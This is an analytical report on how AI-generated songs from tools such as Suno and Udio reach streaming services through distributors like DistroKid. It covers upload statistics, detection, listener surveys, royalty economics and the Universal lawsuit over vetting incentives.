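# AI-generated music on streaming platforms: distributors, vetting and royalties

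## How a recording reaches a streaming service

Streaming services such as Spotify, Apple Music and Deezer pay whoever holds the rights to each recording they play. Most do not accept recordings directly from musicians, so a musician without a record label uses a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to the services and collects the royalties they earn. Some distributors choose whom they work with, but open distributors such as DistroKid and TuneCore accept releases from anyone who signs up.

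The music industry set up this route for people who had recorded something. Suno and Udio, two online song generators, turn a written description into a finished song with vocals, so a person who has never sung or played a note can now have a track to release. A distributor can deliver that track to Spotify in the same way as any other. Where a generated track could be stopped and who has a reason to stop it are separate questions, because a company well placed to check a track may also earn money when it goes through.

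### From upload to payment

The uploader is the person with an account at the distributor, and the rights holder is whoever owns the recording. For an independent musician they are normally the same person, though the distributor starts with only the uploader's word for it. At the far end of the chain is the listener, whose subscription fee or exposure to advertisements pays for everything. (The melody and words have owners of their own, songwriters and publishers, whose royalties largely travel by another route.)

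Suppose a singer records a song at home. She gives the distributor an audio file, a cover image and the metadata, which describes the recording by artist name, title, songwriters, genre and release date.

The distributor then attaches two codes. The International Standard Recording Code (ISRC) identifies the recording. The international standards body ISO (2001) divided the code's twelve characters into a country code, a registrant code, a year and a designation code for the individual recording. The Universal Product Code (UPC), the number under a shop barcode, identifies the release. An album of ten songs therefore has ten ISRCs and one UPC. If one of the songs later appears on a compilation, it keeps its ISRC, and the compilation has its own UPC.

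IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, runs the ISRC system. Under its *ISRC Standard*, any entity that creates sound recordings can obtain the means to assign codes, regardless of its standing with industry associations, so a code does not show that anyone has approved the recording. The reference data for each code, set out in IFPI's *Using ISRC*, includes the artist, title, version, duration, publication date and whether the item is a sound recording or a music video, but not how the sound was made.

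The distributor then delivers the recording to streaming services, of which there may be dozens. To avoid preparing the information differently for each service, record companies, services and rights societies agreed on common message formats through a body called Digital Data Exchange (DDEX). DDEX's *First Digital Data Exchange Standards Established* (2006) announced one format for sending release notices to services and another for returning sales reports, which labels and societies use to pay artists, publishers and composers. The release format is now at version 4.3.2. According to DDEX's *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite (ERN)*, its messages describe the release and its recordings, and state the terms on which the service may offer them to the public. DDEX also runs an online tool that tests whether a message conforms to the format, but the tool doesn't check whether the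 information is true, so a message with a false artist name in the right field would pass.

When the message arrives, the service has to match the song to an artist page, the profile that collects an artist's releases. Artists can share a name, and songs land on the wrong page often enough that a distributor wrote a guide to help musicians fix the problem, Hypebot's *Music on the Wrong Spotify Artist Profile?* (2026). Musicians are responsible for claiming their own pages, which is the last step in The FADER's *Getting Your Music on Streaming Platforms* (2026), a guide for independent artists.

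The song goes live on the release date if the service has found no problems with it. If Apple Music finds a problem with the metadata or files, it tells the distributor, so the singer learns of it indirectly. To withdraw a song, the distributor sends the service a second type of message, which DDEX's *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite (ERN)* (2024) calls a "PurgeReleaseMessage".

After that, the service counts plays and reports them under the recording's code, usually once a month. It pays the distributor based on the song's share of all plays. The distributor deducts any fee or commission and credits the rest to the singer's account.

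### Why the first check falls to distributors

Spotify tells musicians to find a distributor and lists companies that meet its standards for metadata and preventing infringement. Apple works directly with labels and distributors that have large catalogues and the technical skill to deliver them, and encourages everyone else to use one of its preferred distributors.

In September 2018, Spotify began letting a few hundred invited artists upload music free of charge without going through a distributor. The next month it announced that it had bought a stake in DistroKid, and by July 2019 it had abandoned the upload program. Its stated reason, in *We're closing the upload beta program*, was that distributors were already doing this work well, including keeping metadata clean and protecting artists from infringement, and that Spotify would do better to build tools nobody else could offer.

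Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify decides it doesn’t want to be a distributor after all* (2019) suggested that cost was behind the decision. With nearly 40,000 tracks arriving every day, it argued, distribution takes a lot of labour and leaves very thin margins even for companies that charge for it, so a free service open to everyone made little sense for a company that was losing money. This is the outlet's guess, and Spotify's statement does not mention cost, but it fits with a decision by Stem, another distributor. Less than a month earlier, Stem had announced that it would drop tens of thousands of do-it-yourself acts and keep a selected list.

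The services mostly vet distributors, and the distributors are the first to look at songs. Apple says it vets every open distributor it lists, and a low rate of rejected deliveries is one of its qualifications for preferred status. That gives distributors some reason to catch bad metadata before Apple does, but much less reason to catch an AI-generated track with correct metadata, unless Apple would reject that too.

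A few services accept music directly from the people who make it. Anyone can upload a video to YouTube, which also takes deliveries from labels and distributors in the DDEX format. SoundCloud built its business on direct uploads. On Bandcamp, which is as much a shop as a streaming service, artists upload their own music and sell it to fans. Tidal also lets artists upload tracks and makes them available to all listeners, but it pays no royalties on the plays, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL opens direct uploads for indie artists, but tracks won’t earn royalties*. The feature may still be worthwhile for artists who want to be heard, but not for someone uploading tracks in bulk to collect royalties.

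### From label gatekeeping to unlimited uploads

For most of the history of recorded music, record labels decided what reached the shops because they paid to press and ship the discs. CD Baby, founded in 1998, sold discs for musicians without a label and later delivered their music to online stores. TuneCore followed in the mid-2000s, charging a flat fee per release and letting artists keep their royalties. CBS News' *Spotify Will Not Allow Artists To Upload* (2019) reported that CD Baby charged $9.95 for a single and $49 for an album, while DistroKid, which started in 2013, charged $19.99 a year for unlimited uploads. At those prices, releasing a hundred singles in a year cost $995 through CD Baby and $19.99 through DistroKid. Unlimited uploads did little harm while somebody had to write, perform and record every song, because the time that took still limited how much one person could release.

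### What song generators produce, and at what price

A Suno user types a description or pastes in lyrics and gets back a complete song with voice and instruments. Suno's *AI Music Generator* advertises the result "in seconds". Even if it takes longer, waiting is not much of an obstacle, because paying customers can queue up to ten songs at once. Udio works similarly and returns two songs per request, each up to 130 seconds long, according to RGB.ir's *Udio, and the downloads that were switched off*.

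Both companies sell monthly plans that include credits for generating songs. The last two columns below show the differences that matter for streaming, because users can't send a distributor a song they can't download. The prices are for month-by-month payment in November 2026. Paying for a year at once lowers $10 to $8 and $30 to $24.

| Plan | Price per month | Credits | Downloads | Release on streaming services |
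|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno Free | $0 | 50 a day | 7 in total | Not allowed |
| Suno Pro | $10 | 2,500 a month | 20 a month | Allowed |
| Suno Premier | $30 | 10,000 a month | 60 a month, more through Suno Studio | Allowed |
| Udio Standard | $10 | 2,400 a month | None | Not allowed |
| Udio Pro | $30 | 6,000 a month | None | Not allowed |

The Suno prices come from Toolradar's *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026). Blanco's *¿Cuánto cuesta Suno en 2026?* (2026) lists the same credits and download caps. The Udio prices come from Udio's *Changing or canceling your subscription*, and the credits come from its *Credits and credit limits*.

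Until September 2026, paying Suno subscribers could download every song they generated. The Pro plan's 2,500 monthly credits covered up to 500 songs, according to Suno's *Start making music for free*, so a song cost about two cents to generate and nothing extra to download. On 3 September, Suno limited downloads to make it "harder for bad actors to mass-export music", as it wrote in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). Generating a song still costs about two cents if the old rate of five credits a song still applies, but a subscriber on either paid plan who uses the whole download allowance now pays 50 cents for each song they can release.

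The increase is proportionally large but amounts to little money. There are also ways around the cap. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* confirms that subscribers can buy extra downloads, and that Premier customers can export work without limit from Suno Studio, the company's production software. A bulk uploader would apparently need only the Premier plan and the patience to export through Studio.

Free users may keep their seven songs but may not release them. Suno's terms also forbid recording a song as it plays to get around the download caps. In August, Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* pointed out that the company had not explained how it would detect this.

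Udio went much further and switched off all downloads as part of a partnership with Universal Music Group, the largest record company. Udio's *Changes associated with the Universal Music Group ("UMG") partnership* dates the partnership to 29 October 2025. Downloads were still off in November 2026, when Toolradar (2026) found that Udio's terms limited its songs to personal, non-commercial use. The generator is thus the earliest point at which anyone can stop a track, and Udio has had a reason to do so because its partner is a record company.

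### Fully generated and AI-assisted music

A fully generated track is a recording whose sound, including any voice, came entirely from an AI model. The user may have typed only a one-line request for a country ballad, or may have written the lyrics and pasted them into Suno. Both tracks count as fully generated because the definition concerns only the sound. If a singer records her own vocal over a generated backing, or a producer uses AI software to extract a guitar part from an old recording, the result is usually called AI-assisted music instead.

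Current tools make it harder to tell whether a track is fully generated. In *Introducing v6*, Shulman (2026), Suno's co-founder and chief executive, writes that the company's latest models accept audio, images and video as well as text, and can change a single word of a lyric or build a new beat around a sampled riff. If a songwriter uploads a voice memo, the finished track may contain some of that performance or none of it. Suno also lets paying subscribers generate songs in their own voice. When the model generates all the vocals, the track is fully generated by the test above, though the subscriber may well not think of it that way.

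Rules now depend on whether a track is fully or partly AI-generated. White (2026) reported in *Spotify Gives Artists More Control Over AI Impersonation* that Tidal moved in November 2026 to ban fully AI-generated music, a ban that does not cover a singer with a generated backing. Applying it requires knowing how a track was made, but the distributor, which sees the track first, has little information beyond the finished audio file and what the uploader wrote on the form.

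## How much generated music is uploaded and how much of it is played

Since January 2025, the French streaming service Deezer has used its own detection software to estimate from a track's sound whether an AI model generated it. Every few months, Deezer announces how many fully generated tracks it receives each day. Apple and Spotify have released only scattered figures, so most of what outsiders know about the growth in these uploads comes from Deezer.

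### Deezer's daily count

Deezer's count of AI-generated uploads rose ninefold between January 2025 and June 2026. The last two columns of the table below are estimates. Total uploads are each count divided by its share, and other uploads are that total minus the generated tracks.

| Date | Fully generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Estimated total a day | Estimated other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
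| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 111,000 | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 107,000 | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 147,000 | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 154,000 | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 170,000 | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | – | – |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | – | – |

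The November 2025 figures come from a press release by Deezer (2025), and the June 2026 figures from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The October count comes from *AI music toggle lets users filter content* by Wendel (2026), Deezer's press contact. The three earliest counts come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, and the January and April 2026 figures from its *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. The remaining shares come from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) and, for September 2025, PUSH.fm's *Deezer reports 60,000 AI-generated tracks uploaded daily*.

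The last two rows have no estimates because Deezer gave a share only for its peak days, and dividing an average count by a peak share would make the total too low. In its notes to editors, Deezer claims that AI songs were a majority of uploads only "on peak days". The Next Web reported that they made up more than half of Deezer's June uploads, and Deezer's headline can be read that way.

Deezer's October count may be the June figure repeated, because the company had used almost the same sentence about "nearly 90,000" tracks in July. If so, it gives no early sign of whether Suno's cap on downloads, introduced on 3 September, reduced uploads.

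### Added to other uploads

Between January 2025 and April 2026, daily uploads to Deezer rose by about 70,000 tracks, 65,000 of them generated. Other uploads stayed between roughly 77,000 and 97,000 a day. Generated music has mostly added to what people were already releasing rather than replacing it.

The estimate of total uploads holds even if the detector is poor. If it missed half of all generated tracks, the count and the share would both be halved, and dividing the count by the share would give the same total. The split between generated and other tracks does depend on the detector. If Deezer's software got better at recognising generators during 2025, part of the apparent growth in generated tracks comes from better detection, and the early figures for "other" tracks include generated ones that it missed. The figures for "other" tracks also include AI-assisted music, which Deezer doesn't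 count as generated.

Rounding may also explain some of the apparent dip in other uploads in September 2025. If the true count of generated tracks that month was 34,000 rather than 30,000, the estimate for other tracks would be 87,000 instead of 77,000.

The number of other uploads could also have held steady because newcomers replaced some musicians who switched from recording to generating. Spotify was receiving nearly 40,000 tracks a day in 2019, which suggests that uploads were growing well before song generators were in wide use, and ordinary uploads might have kept growing without them. But this compares two different services, and fifteen months of data is not enough to settle the question.

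### Other estimates of the share

Deezer has a commercial interest in making the problem look large, because since January 2026 it has offered to license its detector to other streaming services, rights organisations and distributors. It says Billboard uses the tool to determine which songs in its charts are AI-generated. Deezer is also a fairly small service, with 9.7 million subscribers according to LexisNexis. Its size is probably less of a concern than its commercial interest, since distributors typically send the same release to many services and Deezer's intake should therefore resemble that of the others.

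Deezer's totals are also hard to reconcile with its daily counts. It says it detected 13.4 million generated tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. The difference is nearly 29 million tracks in eight months, or about 118,000 a day, well above any daily count it has announced. Deezer may have run its detector over music it already held, which would raise the total without affecting the daily count.

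Apple provides the most useful check because it built its own detector. Oliver Schusser, the Apple Music vice president, said in an April 2026 interview that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI", according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. Deezer's share that month was 44%, but Schusser didn't give an exact figure, so the two estimates may be closer than they look.

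SubmitHub, a platform where musicians submit songs to playlists and blogs, got a lower number from a third detector, after analysing more than a million pieces of music released in July 2026. Simpson's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* reported that SubmitHub found 23.2% to be fully generated and another 15.3% to contain AI-generated audio that people had modified or processed. Deezer would leave that second group out of its count.

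SubmitHub's sample may explain part of the gap. Deezer receives about 170,000 tracks a day, or around five million a month. SubmitHub examined perhaps a fifth as many, so its result depends a good deal on which tracks it examined. Its detector may also be wrong in either direction. When SubmitHub asked artists whose music it had flagged in 2026, 31% maintained that they had used no AI tools. Simpson observed that either the detector is flagging innocent people or some producers are embarrassed to admit using AI, and both could be true. Like Deezer, SubmitHub has a stake in the matter, since Bandcamp and the dance-music shop Traxsource use its detector.

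Spotify's figures can't be compared with any of these because they cover spam, which is a broader category than generated music. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'* reported in September 2025 that the company had removed more than 75 million tracks in twelve months. In October 2026, Spotify said that it had kept more than 50 million "AI slop and spam tracks" out of recommendations over the previous year, and again put the total number of spam tracks removed at more than 75 million (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*). Spotify did not say how much of the spam came from an AI model, and removals don't show what share of uploads or plays generated music accounts for.

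According to the three detectors, between a quarter and a half of new releases in mid-2026 were fully generated. Deezer's estimate is the highest and SubmitHub's is the lowest.

### How much of it people play

Generated music makes up a far smaller share of listening than of uploads. It accounted for around 0.5% of streams on Deezer in November 2025, when it made up 34% of uploads, according to Music In Africa. Deezer put its share of streams at 1–3% by July 2026 and again in October. The share from people choosing to listen is smaller still, because Deezer judged up to 85% of plays of generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent.

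Generated music makes up half of uploads to Deezer but only 1–3% of streams, partly because Deezer keeps every track it detects as generated out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. The company itself gives this as the reason for the low share. Listeners have to search for a generated song, follow a link to it or already have it in a playlist. The gap between uploads and streams therefore overstates how unpopular generated music is, and it is weak evidence of what people would play if Deezer treated all music alike.

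Comparing uploads with streams is also unfair to anything new, because the uploads all arrived in one day while the streams are spread over decades of recordings. A singer's new home recording on Deezer would probably get very few plays too. A fairer test would compare generated tracks with other tracks by unknown artists uploaded in the same month.

The number of generated tracks Deezer had detected roughly tripled between the end of 2025 and August 2026, while their share of plays grew two- to sixfold, from 0.5% to 1–3%. The share may have grown because more generated tracks were available, with a typical one doing no better than before, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that listeners are warming to generated music.

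Apple's listening figures are similar or lower. Schusser put generated music at below 0.5% of usage in April 2026. The following month, in an open letter to record labels and other industry partners, Apple described it as "significantly less than 1%" of plays, 9to5Mac reported. Apple has a reason to reassure the labels, but its figures do not depend on Deezer's detector. AppleInsider attributed the low figure to people finding music through editorial promotion, cultural relevance and the artist's identity, which puts anonymous tracks at a disadvantage.

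### Generated acts that found an audience

Generated music's average share of plays is small, but some generated acts attracted real attention. They are the main evidence that listeners want some of it.

The Velvet Sundown, a rock band made up of imaginary musicians, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025. Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026) reports that the band's creators distributed AI-generated photos of the musicians, and that the episode started a debate about transparency. The listener count is a weaker sign of popularity than it sounds, because Spotify includes anyone who plays a single song, even if they only let a playlist run. It is also unclear how many would have listened had they known the musicians were not real.

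Xania Monet is a stronger case. Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet, releases music under that name, writing the lyrics and using Suno to turn them into songs. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) names Xania Monet among the generated acts that reached the Billboard charts. One of the songs entered a radio play chart in autumn 2025, after the press had reported how Jones worked. Radio stations chose to play it, so bots on a streaming service could not have produced that result directly. The recordings still count as fully generated, though Jones wrote the words and put her name to the project.

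Michigan Public also names Breaking Rust, a country act whose "Walk My Walk" reached number one on Billboard's chart of country downloads in November 2025. Few people still pay to download individual songs, so topping that chart takes far fewer buyers than topping the main country chart. Either some people liked the song enough to buy it, or someone paid to make it look like a hit.

Sienna Rose, a soul singer, had several songs on Spotify's viral chart in January 2026. Deezer's detector flagged many of her recordings as generated, but there is much less evidence about who or what made them than for Xania Monet's.

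Four acts are very few compared with the 42 million tracks Deezer has detected, and they drew public attention because they were unusual. They show that a rule against all fully generated music would remove some songs that people sought out, but they aren't evidence that people are looking for the typical upload.

### What listeners notice and what they want

Deezer has commissioned the polling company Ipsos to run two surveys on generated music. For the first, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people aged 18 to 65 online between 6 and 10 October 2025, in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. It set quotas to make each national sample proportional to the population, and 6,791 of the respondents used music streaming. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) presented the second survey in November 2026. It again covered 9,000 people in the same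 countries, 6,672 of them streaming users.

The best-known result is that 97% of people in the first survey could not tell generated music from human-made music. About 71% were surprised that they could not, according to LexisNexis. The test used two AI songs and one real song. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, flipping a coin for each song would have produced a pass rate of about 12%, but only 3% passed. This suggests that most people erred in the same direction, perhaps by taking convincing generated songs for human ones, or that many answered that they didn't know. Respondents evidently failed to recognise these particular songs, but a different selection of three could have produced quite a different figure.

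In the second survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully generated music. But Deezer found at least one such track in the playlists of nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October 2026. These are different groups, but if both figures held for the same group, at least about 31% would have a generated track without realising it.

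The 57% is less certain than the upload counts, because one wrongly flagged track in a person's playlists adds that person to the total. Deezer claims that it wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000 and errors were random, about a tenth of people with 1,000 human-made tracks and no generated ones would be counted by mistake. At one in 1,000, nearly two thirds would be. The finding is also compatible with low listening figures, since a single forgotten track in a long playlist adds almost nothing to the number of plays.

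More respondents wanted services to label generated music than wanted to filter it out. In the first survey, 80% agreed that services should clearly label fully generated music, and 73% of streaming users wanted to know when a service was recommending it. 45% wanted to be able to filter it out, and 40% said they would skip it. A year later, support for labelling was again 80%, this time for both fully generated and AI-assisted music, while 41% of streaming users wanted a filter. In the second survey, 61% said they would listen to a fully generated song at least once out of curiosity, down five points from 2025.

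These answers suit Deezer, which already labels generated music and sells technology to detect it. People also readily agree that something should be clearly labelled when agreeing requires nothing of them. The preference for labels over filters is more believable, because Deezer was about to introduce a filter and would presumably have welcomed stronger demand for one.

Some evidence from outside Deezer suggests that interest in AI music is falling. Michigan Public reported that interest declined between May and November in a survey by Luminate, a music data company, as some people's views turned from positive to negative. About a third of respondents were indifferent. Respondents viewed fully generated performances more negatively than other uses of AI. In the second Ipsos survey, which found a similar divide, 54% considered it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create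 a full track with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master one.

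## How distributors and royalty-share upload services make their money

Most of the AI-generated tracks that Deezer counts reach it through distributors. Some distributors charge a flat annual fee, some charge for each release, and some take a share of the royalties. The fee structure determines what an additional upload is worth to the distributor and how much the distributor can afford to spend on checking it.

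An uploader who makes 1,000 songs with Suno, at 50 cents a song, spends about $500. Releasing all of them as separate singles under the same artist name can cost from nothing to nearly $15,000.

### The price of releasing 1,000 tracks

DistroKid's cheapest plan costs $24.99 a year, according to RouteNote's *DistroKid Pricing* and Loop Fans' *DistroKid Pricing 2026* (2026). It covers unlimited uploads for one artist, who keeps all the royalties. The latest rise, from $22.99, took effect on 2 April 2025, according to Music Nonstop's *DistroKid* (2025). Ditto Music, a competitor, publishes a comparison that lists starting prices of $24.99 for TuneCore's unlimited plan and $19 for its own.

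| Distributor and plan | Price | Share of royalties kept | Upfront cost of 1,000 singles | Upfront cost of one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto, unlimited | $19 a year | None | $19 | $0 |
| DistroKid Musician, unlimited | $24.99 a year | None | $24.99 | $0 |
| TuneCore, unlimited | $24.99 a year | None | $24.99 | $0 |
| TuneCore, per single | $14.99 each | None | $14,990 | $14.99 |
| CD Baby, per single | $9.95 each | 9% | $9,950 | $9.95 |
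| UnitedMasters, no subscription | Free | 10% | $0 | $0 |

The prices per single come from Loop Fans, and the UnitedMasters terms come from Ditto. RouteNote, another distributor, also has a free tier, on which it has long kept 15% of royalties.

CD Baby's total depends on whether the uploader releases the songs as singles or albums. Ditto lists CD Baby's price as $9.99 "per release". If an album costs the same as a single, 100 albums of ten songs would cost $999, which is still forty times DistroKid's fee.

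DistroKid's fee rises with the number of artist names, but not with the number of tracks. An older price list in RouteNote's *DistroKid quietly up their pricing by up to 15%* runs from $89.99 a year for five names to $1,349.99 for a hundred. The five-name price hasn't changed since, so the others may not have either. At those prices, an uploader posing as a hundred artists with ten songs each would pay about 54 times as much as one who put all 1,000 songs under a single name, but still only $1.35 a song per year.

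For music that hardly anyone plays, free upload costs less than DistroKid. Ten per cent of royalties comes to less than DistroKid's $24.99 annual fee until the whole catalogue earns $250 a year, or 25 cents a track for 1,000 tracks. Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* reported Luminate figures showing that 73% of the 253 million tracks on streaming services got fewer than 100 plays in 2025, and almost half got fewer than ten.

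### What the distributor earns from a track and could spend on checking it

Suppose the 1,000 tracks earn $500 a year between them, or 50 cents each. UnitedMasters would make five cents a year from each track. CD Baby would make $9.95 per track at the start and about four and a half cents per track each year after that. DistroKid would make only its $24.99 for all 1,000 tracks.

If the distributor paid someone $15 an hour to spend two minutes on each song, checking the title, the cover and part of the audio, the review would cost 50 cents a song, or $500 for the 1,000-song catalogue. CD Baby could cover that with a small share of the upload fee. UnitedMasters would need ten years of commission to recover the cost, and DistroKid would spend twenty times what the customer paid for the year. Automated checks are much cheaper, which is presumably why high-volume distributors depend on them.

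Paying people to listen wouldn't reliably identify generated music, given how badly respondents did in Deezer's listening test. They might still notice a famous artist's name on the wrong song, or a thousand near-identical piano pieces.

Selective distributors also take a percentage, but they choose their artists first. At a commission of, say, 20%, the example catalogue would bring in $100 a year, a small return for listening to 1,000 songs. One act earning $50,000 would bring in $10,000. Such a company has little financial reason to accept bulk uploaders, whether or not it objects to AI. Stem dropped its do-it-yourself acts for much the same reason.

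### Boomy, a generator that also published

Boomy, a Californian company, offered song generation and distribution together several years before Suno appeared. A user chose a style, the software generated a song in seconds, and the user could submit it for release on Spotify and other services. Boomy kept 20% of the royalties and passed on the rest. On those terms, Boomy would make $100 a year from the 1,000-track catalogue, and the uploader would not need a separate generator or distributor.

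By the spring of 2023, Boomy claimed that its users had made more than 14 million songs, which it said was about 14% of the world's recorded music. In early May, Spotify removed about 7% of the tracks Boomy had delivered (tens of thousands of songs) and stopped accepting new ones. Universal Music Group had alerted streaming services to suspicious plays. The complaint was about artificial streaming, meaning plays by bots or paid accounts, not the use of AI to make the music. Spotify left the remaining tracks up and began accepting Boomy's releases again within days. Later in 2023, ADA, the distribution arm of Warner Music Group, agreed to distribute music by selected Boomy users.

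Most generated songs never reach a distributor. If tens of thousands of songs were 7% of Boomy's catalogue on Spotify, that catalogue held at most about 1.4 million tracks, or a tenth of what users had made. Suno's users seem to release an even smaller proportion. They were generating roughly 7 million tracks a day in early 2026, according to AI Musicpreneur, a website for people who make music with AI. Deezer was then receiving 60,000 to 75,000 generated tracks a day from all sources.

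A company paid by royalty share earns nothing from a song that nobody plays, so it has less reason to want enormous numbers of uploads than it might seem. Its income depends on plays, and a fake play earns it as much as a real one until the streaming service notices. That doesn't mean Boomy knew about the fake plays or wanted them. For several days none of its users could release anything on Spotify, which presumably cost Boomy more than its 20% of the royalties on the removed songs.

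### DistroKid's size and owners

DistroKid matters most here because it appears to deliver more music than any other open distributor. It claims to handle 30% to 40% of new releases worldwide, according to Music Business Worldwide's *CVC Capital Partners to acquire majority stake in DistroKid* (2026), while Music Week reported the claim as roughly 40%. Others repeat the range as an estimate, but it seems to come from DistroKid itself.

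Court filings provide a firmer number. Houghton (2026) reported in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* that DistroKid delivered nearly 12 million tracks to one major streaming service in six months, more than half of everything that service received. That is about 66,000 tracks a day, which would be 62% of the average of 106,000 new tracks a day that Luminate counted across streaming services in 2025, but only 39% of the roughly 170,000 that Deezer was receiving each day in April 2026. DistroKid's own range could therefore be right for some services and too low for others.

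The number of artists on DistroKid is less clear. Music Business Worldwide reported more than 2 million in July 2026, while DistroKid claimed more than four million in the December court motion (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). One subscription can cover up to a hundred artist names, so neither figure is the number of paying customers.

DistroKid's owners have changed several times since Spotify bought its stake. In August 2021, the investment firm Insight Partners invested at a valuation of $1.3 billion, and multiple sources told Axios that the deal gave Insight a majority (*DistroKid raises funding at $1.3 billion valuation*, 2021). Spotify sold some of its shares at the time. In July 2026, the private equity firm CVC Capital Partners agreed to buy a majority, with Insight keeping a large minority stake. CVC did not disclose the price, though Music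 Business Worldwide had reported in January that about $2 billion was under discussion. In October, Create Music Group, a music company that also has a distribution business, bought a minority stake of unknown size, according to *Create Music Group steigt bei DistroKid ein* (Nehrkorn, 2026).

### Does a flat fee remove the incentive?

Universal sued DistroKid in September 2026. In its motion to dismiss, DistroKid argued that it has no reason to welcome bad actors because it charges a flat fee and earns no more when a customer uploads more.

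Once a customer has paid DistroKid's $24.99 fee, each additional track adds costs but no revenue, so a customer who uploads 1,000 songs is worth less to the company than one who uploads five. A three-minute song at CD quality takes up about 32 megabytes, so 1,000 of them take up 32 gigabytes. Storing them for a year at two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical list price for online storage, would cost about $8, or nearly a third of the fee. DistroKid probably pays less than list price, but it also has to send each file to dozens of services, count its plays and answer the customer's emails.

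Streaming services also penalize distributors for bad uploads. Spotify fines labels and distributors for tracks with flagrantly artificial plays, and Apple counts rejected deliveries against a distributor's preferred status. A service could stop accepting a distributor's music altogether, as Spotify briefly did with Boomy.

These threats have limits, because a distributor can pass a penalty on to the uploader, and penalties for fake plays don't apply to generated tracks whose plays are real. Cutting off DistroKid would also be a much bigger step than cutting off Boomy, since a streaming service that did so would lose perhaps a third or more of its new releases, including those of many musicians who had done nothing wrong.

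The argument is weaker for new customers, because song generators give non-musicians something to distribute. Suno had 2 million paying subscribers in February 2026, according to AI Musicpreneur. If one in ten of them took DistroKid's cheapest plan, DistroKid would collect about $5 million a year that it could not have earned from people who record their own music. A flat fee for unlimited uploads also appeals most to people with the most to upload, so DistroKid can benefit from attracting them even if it gains nothing from each extra track.

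DistroKid can also earn more from each release than the flat fee suggests, because it sells optional extras on top of the subscription and says that some apply to individual releases. One extra keeps music available after the subscription lapses, and Ditto, a competitor, puts its price at $29. SoundCloud, another competitor, estimates that a moderately active artist who buys such extras spends $150 to more than $300 a year. A serious musician with two singles might well pay to keep them online. Our bulk uploader would have to spend $29,000 to do the same for 1,000 singles and almost certainly wouldn't. Paid extras therefore give DistroKid little reason to want bulk uploads, even though they give it a reason to want more releases in general.

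Universal also has a theory that DistroKid tolerates unauthorised uploads because a bigger catalogue raises the company's valuation (Houghton, 2026, *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft*). DistroKid does advertise its share of all new music, which every mass upload increases. But a buyer would presumably look mainly at subscriptions and profit, and there is no public evidence that CVC paid for the number of tracks. According to Making Scene's *Your Distributor Is Becoming Your Storefront*, new investment could create pressure for more subscribers and more paid extras, though neither company has announced such plans. If that pressure comes, it will favour signing up Suno users over turning them away.

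The cost of review seems to me the most serious problem for DistroKid's argument.

A distributor that charges a flat annual fee earns nothing extra from another track, so it has no incentive to seek more tracks and no added revenue to pay for reviewing them. Every check comes out of the same $24.99, so it is cheapest to let tracks through and deal with complaints later. Reviewing 12 million tracks by hand every six months, at two minutes a track and $15 an hour, would take 400,000 hours and cost $6 million. If 2 million artists paid $24.99 each, subscriptions would bring in about $50 million a year, and review would use up about a quarter of it. DistroKid could perhaps afford that, but it would have to raise prices or accept a much lower profit.

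Strict enforcement also costs distributors money. Houghton (2026) reported in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* that DistroKid began removing tracks in large numbers after Universal sued, and that some artists complained it had taken down music they had made themselves. Smith (2026), in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*, asked how many of the removed tracks had nothing to do with AI. Each mistaken removal means a support request from a paying customer, and possibly a cancelled subscription.

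DistroKid's argument therefore counters the claim that it profits from each extra track, but not the claim that it profits from customers who arrive with generated music, or saves money by not checking them closely. The argument also fits Universal less well, because Universal owns CD Baby, which takes a 9% commission and so, unlike DistroKid, earns more when its customers' plays go up.

### Which distributor generated tracks come through

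Two samples suggest that about three quarters of AI music reaches streaming services through DistroKid. DistroKid distributed 75.8% of the first sample, which covers 1,551 tracks from early 2026, and 77.6% of the second, which covers 1,743 tracks by 886 artists. Suno was involved in making 90.4% of the tracks in the first sample and 92.8% in the second.

Press reports disagree about where these numbers come from. The figures match a report that the Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA) published on 15 April 2026, but Boles attributes the first sample to the Streaming Integrity Initiative, an anti-fraud scheme run by the trade body IFPI. Boles has probably confused the two similar names. Universal joined the IFPI scheme and DistroKid did not, so a sample from the scheme would be evidence from DistroKid's opponents. SIQA runs charts and awards for AI music, which puts it closer to the uploaders'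 side.

Houghton credits SIQA with the second sample's distributor figure of 77.6%, which probably comes from the mid-year report that SIQA announced in *Inaugural AI Music Awards Coming to Los Angeles This November* (2026). Houghton describes the figure once as a share of the tracks made with Suno and once as a share of all AI releases whose distributor SIQA could identify. If the first description is right, DistroKid's share of the whole sample could be as low as 72%, which makes little difference.

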